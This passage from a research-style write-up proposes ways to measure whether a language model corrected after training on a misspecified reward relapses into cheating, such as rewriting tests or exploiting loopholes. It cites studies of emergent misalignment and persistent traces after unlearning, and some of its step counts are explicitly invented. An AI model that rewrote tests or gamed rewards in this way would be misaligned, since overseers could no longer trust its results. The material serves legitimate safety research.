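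| Recovers more slowly than the from-scratch run | The wrong reward did harm, and its behaviour is still easy to reactivate | The wrong reward did harm, and either the correction removed its behaviour or the network has become slow to learn anything |

A policy can recover quickly and also relapse quickly. Suppose a language model can both solve programming problems and rewrite the tests, and it rewrites them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The wrong reward raises z to 4, so the model cheats 98 per cent of the time. The correction lowers z to −4, and the rate falls to 2 per cent. Neither skill has changed, so re-exposure to the wrong reward only has to raise z again. Someone who looked only at the fast recovery would miss this risk and think the correction had been a complete success.

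A model can also recover quickly but incompletely. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), 107 steps of corrective training lowered a model's rate of misaligned answers to 2.4 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent after the same amount of generic training. But its score for task quality remained more than 10 points below the base model's 85.5.

### An index for relapse

The Anamnesis Index compares an unlearned model's relearning time with that of a model that never saw the data. For relapse, it becomes

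relapse index = r_corrected / r_never

Here r is the number of steps of re-exposure to the misspecified reward before the wrong behaviour reaches a fixed rate on held-out tasks. An index well below 1 means that the corrected policy relearns the wrong behaviour much faster than a comparable policy first learns it.

The step counts in the next table are invented. They are for a language model that can cheat in at least half of its answers once it has learned to exploit a loophole.

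| Model | Steps on the wrong reward until it cheats in 50% of answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, during the misspecified phase | 90 |
| Never-misspecified run, on first exposure | 120 |
| Corrected run, on re-exposure | 12 |

The relapse index is 12/120 = 0.10. Suppose the corrected run also needed only 40 steps on the correct reward to reach a target that took the from-scratch run 80. Its savings would be 0.5, and the model would belong in the top left cell of the earlier table.

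Comparing the relapse with the model's own first exposure, instead of with the control, can hide a trace. If the corrected run had taken 100 steps to relapse, compared with the original model's 90, the correction would look thorough. But the index against the never-misspecified run would be 0.83, which would still indicate a trace. Comparing with the first exposure leaves out the effect of correct training, which in this example makes any model slower to start cheating.

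If the never-misspecified run never reaches the threshold, the index has only an upper limit. With a budget of 200 steps, a relapse after 12 steps would put the index below 0.06.

The corrected policy may also still misbehave slightly more often than the control when re-exposure begins, which gives it a head start. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* addresses a similar problem in a study of invented facts. Models that had once learned a fact still favoured the right answer slightly more than the controls did, even after partly forgetting it. The study therefore measured each model's gain from its own starting point, then used regression to estimate the relearning advantage for facts on which the model and its control had started level. The advantage remained with all three seeds. An experimenter could do the same with a corrected policy, using held-out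 tasks in place of facts.

To decide whether two models behave alike, the same study set a margin of 0.03 for the distance between their answer distributions. But models with the same training history and different seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have failed the test. The experimenter should measure this variation between seeds before choosing a margin.

A different approach is to fix the number of steps and measure how much of the behaviour returns. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) uses

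R_k = (a_k − a_0)/(a_ref − a_0),

where a_0 is the damaged model's accuracy before retraining, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the accuracy of a matched reference model. A model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost accuracy during later instruction tuning, but regained at least half of the loss in five updates. This measure avoids choosing a threshold. However, a_ref shows how well the reference performs, not how fast it learns, so the from-scratch run is still needed to judge whether five updates is fast.

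### Re-exposure after an opposite stage

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested both directions with supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on one kind of answer, then on the opposite kind, then on the first kind again, mainly to see whether a longer first stage would make the third stage faster.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, starting from base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety training. The safety tests excluded Qwen because its base version already showed signs of such training. All the models first had some ordinary instruction training. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and each experiment had three seeds.

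| Data | First and third stages | Second stage | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Recovery |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or incorrect advice | Correct advice | Relapse |
| IMDb film reviews | Positive reviews, or negative ones | The opposite | Either |

The third stage started from a second-stage checkpoint whose score had returned to its level before the first stage, so that it wouldn't have a head start. The score had to be within 0.005 of that level for safety and sentiment, and within 0.03 for misalignment, which was measured with only 44 prompts. The learning rate was constant and the same in every stage, so a falling rate can't explain the results.

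Models trained for longer in the first stage adapted faster in the third on all the datasets. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming. In models that had been misaligned and then realigned, a few steps of harmful training brought the misalignment back. This agrees with the length-matched cycles in *An Emergent Mirage*, where realignment did not prevent a second misalignment.

The theory explains how two models can behave equally well and still relapse at different speeds. Let S be the probability that a model gives an answer of the kind being trained, such as a cheating one. In the simplest case, the model gives a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and training on one answer does not directly affect the scores of others. One small training step then changes S by approximately

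ΔS = η S(1 − S) [(q₊ − q₋)·p − S Σq₊² + (1 − S) Σq₋²].

Here η is the learning rate, p is the distribution of answers in the training data, and q₊ and q₋ are the model's distributions over cheating and honest answers, respectively. The term containing p is the driving force, the pull of the training data. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state and tends to push it back from either extreme.

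Suppose there are two ways to cheat and two honest answers, and the training data always show the first way to cheat. Two models both cheat 10 per cent of the time and divide their honest answers equally. When the never-exposed model cheats, it uses the two methods equally often. The sum in the brackets is then

0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90.

The corrected model uses the first method in 90 per cent of the cases in which it cheats, so its sum is

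0.9 − 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.27.

The corrected model's cheating rate initially rises 41 per cent faster than the other model's, although a test that only counted cheating would have given both the same score. Earlier training has left a preference for some cheating answers over others, which Huang and colleagues call a posterior imprint.

They looked for this imprint in Gemma-2-2B by measuring the probability the model assigned to the first-stage data after its behaviour had returned to the baseline. The table gives the average log-probability per token over the three seeds. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability.

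| First-stage data | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The model trained for 1,024 steps on safe answers, then on enough unsafe data to cancel the effect of those steps on its behaviour. It still assigned each token of the safe answers about 40 per cent more probability than the base model did. The trend is clear for reviews and safe answers but noisy for misaligned advice, which is the case closest to a relapse.

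The base model is also not a fair control, because it had no second stage. Training on negative reviews probably makes all film reviews more likely, including positive ones. For positive reviews, 85 per cent of the total rise has already occurred after a first stage of 128 steps, and some of it may come from this general effect.

The size of the speed-up is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues show it as learning curves and give no ratio of step counts, so we can't state a relapse index. They also describe no never-exposed model in the third stage. The first stage can partly serve as a from-scratch comparison because it started from about the same score. But a model in its third stage has had much more fine-tuning in total, and a longer first stage adds to that total. A better control would have a first stage of equal length on unrelated text, followed by the same second and third stages.

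The tolerance of 0.03 for misalignment is another weakness, because a model with a misalignment rate of 2 per cent and one with a rate of 5 per cent could both fall within it. In the equation, the speed of change is proportional to S(1 − S), so the second model would start to relapse 2.4 times as fast as the first, other things being equal. This matters only if the baseline rate was low.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests, using answers that ranged from a single fixed sentence to replies in ten different styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on more uniform answers lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. A correction based on varied examples may therefore be harder to undo, although this experiment had no re-exposure stage. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and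 they leave reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

### Comparisons with models that had no earlier exposure

The closest comparisons with a never-exposed model also come from supervised learning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. If German stands for the misspecified reward and French for the correct one, the models trained only on French correspond to never-misspecified runs.

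After the switch, the German-to-French models reached 80 per cent accuracy in French in 30 per cent fewer steps than the French-only controls. With the same total number of updates, the switched models ended at 93.6 per cent and the controls at 93.7. By then, the switched models' accuracy in German had fallen to that of a model that ignores the sound. But when Plantinga and colleagues trained both groups on German, the switched models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the controls, a relapse index of 0.86.

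Models in a further control had learned English before French. The models that had learned German before French needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps to relearn German than these controls needed to learn it. For every 100 steps the French-only models took, the models that had learned English took about 98 and those that had learned German about 86. Almost all the savings therefore came from the earlier German training rather than from having learned just any language before French.

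Plantinga and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the advantage most, so the trace was mainly in the low-level processing of sound. The learning rate did not fall late in training, so a late drop in the rate cannot explain why the early features persisted. Layer swapping is a useful addition to a relapse test because it shows where the trace is.

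*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* found an effect of similar size for facts in a small language model. Restoring a partly forgotten fact took about 18 per cent fewer updates than teaching a new one, a saving of less than one update because facts took only about four to learn. The study also tested models that had first learned a wrong answer to the same question, which is similar to starting with a misspecified reward. These models showed no detectable advantage and no clear disadvantage in learning the right answer afterwards.

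Training a model to match another's behaviour does not remove such traces. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained models that already had a skill, such as Korean or multiplication, to reproduce the outputs of an oracle model that had never learned it. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, these models still relearned the skill faster than the oracle learned it. A corrected policy could likewise behave exactly like a never-misspecified one until someone trains it on the old reward again.

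### Skills overlap

Relearning tests are easier to apply to facts than to policies. Deeb and Roger could train a model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest because the facts were independent, and they excluded questions that tested skills from their hazardous-topics set. A policy's behaviours usually overlap, so an agent that relearns how to exploit one loophole may become better at finding others, even if it never exploited them before.

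The experimenter can use the control to measure this overlap. Suppose the misspecified phase had two loopholes, and the correction closed both. The experimenter reopens the first loophole, trains the corrected and never-misspecified models on it, and tests both on the second. If the corrected model then cheats in 60 per cent of answers and the never-misspecified model in 45 per cent, only the 15-point difference can count as a trace of earlier training. Training on the first loophole would have produced the other 45 points in any model.

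### The policy chooses its own data

In an unlearning test, the experimenter supplies the relearning data, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own. It can't be rewarded for the wrong behaviour until it tries it, so the relapse time includes the wait for the first attempt.

Suppose each update uses 256 answers. A corrected model that cheats once in 1,000 answers will first cheat after about 4 updates on average, while a never-misspecified model that cheats once in 10,000 will take about 39. The relapse index would therefore be low even if both models learned equally fast after finding the loophole. The corrected model's higher rate of attempts is a real effect of its training history, but it reflects leftover behaviour rather than hidden skill.

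The experimenter can find out why a corrected model relapses faster by running the relapse test twice, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with a fixed sequence of answers, some of which exploit the loophole. If the model relapses faster only in the ordinary test, it mainly tries the wrong behaviour more often. If it also relapses faster on the fixed answers, its weights have made the behaviour easier to learn. Step counts from the two tests are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appears in far fewer steps with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

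### General skills can look like recovered competence

An agent trained on a wrong reward from random weights has no intended behaviour to suppress, so if it recovers faster than the from-scratch run, it must have learned something useful in the misspecified phase, such as how to move around.

Training on rewards may even make a model a faster learner in general. Schulz (2026) tested this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, using pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B playing a simple game. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game. The first copy's expected score rose by 4.0 percentage points more, and it had the advantage in all eight pairs. It was also faster to learn answer sequences that had never earned a special reward, so it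 was not just relearning an old answer.

Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as copies trained on rewards unrelated to their answers. The difference therefore came mostly from a benefit of training on rewards that the model could control. Most misspecified rewards are of this kind. The model and the game were small, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

A control trained first on a third reward would help, as the English-to-French models did. In the gridworld, this agent could spend the first phase learning to reach a particular corner and then train on the correct reward. If it recovers as fast as the corrected agent, general skills are enough to explain the corrected agent's speed.

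### A slow relapse may be lost plasticity

A high relapse index can mean that the correction was thorough or that the network has become slow to learn anything. The second possibility can be checked by comparing how long copies of both models take to learn a neutral task that neither has trained on.

Suppose the corrected model takes 150 steps to relapse and the never-misspecified model takes 120 to learn the wrong behaviour, giving an index of 1.25. On the neutral task, the corrected model takes 90 steps and the never-misspecified model takes 60, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing 1.25 by 1.5 gives 0.83, so the corrected model returned to its old behaviour faster than we would expect from its general slowness. This adjustment assumes the slowdown is similar on both tasks, and would be more reliable with several neutral tasks.

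Larger weights can also slow learning, so Schulz gave every copy a fresh optimiser before the final test and rescaled its weights without changing its outputs. Doing the same before a relapse test would keep the corrected model from seeming resistant to the old reward merely because its weights had grown.
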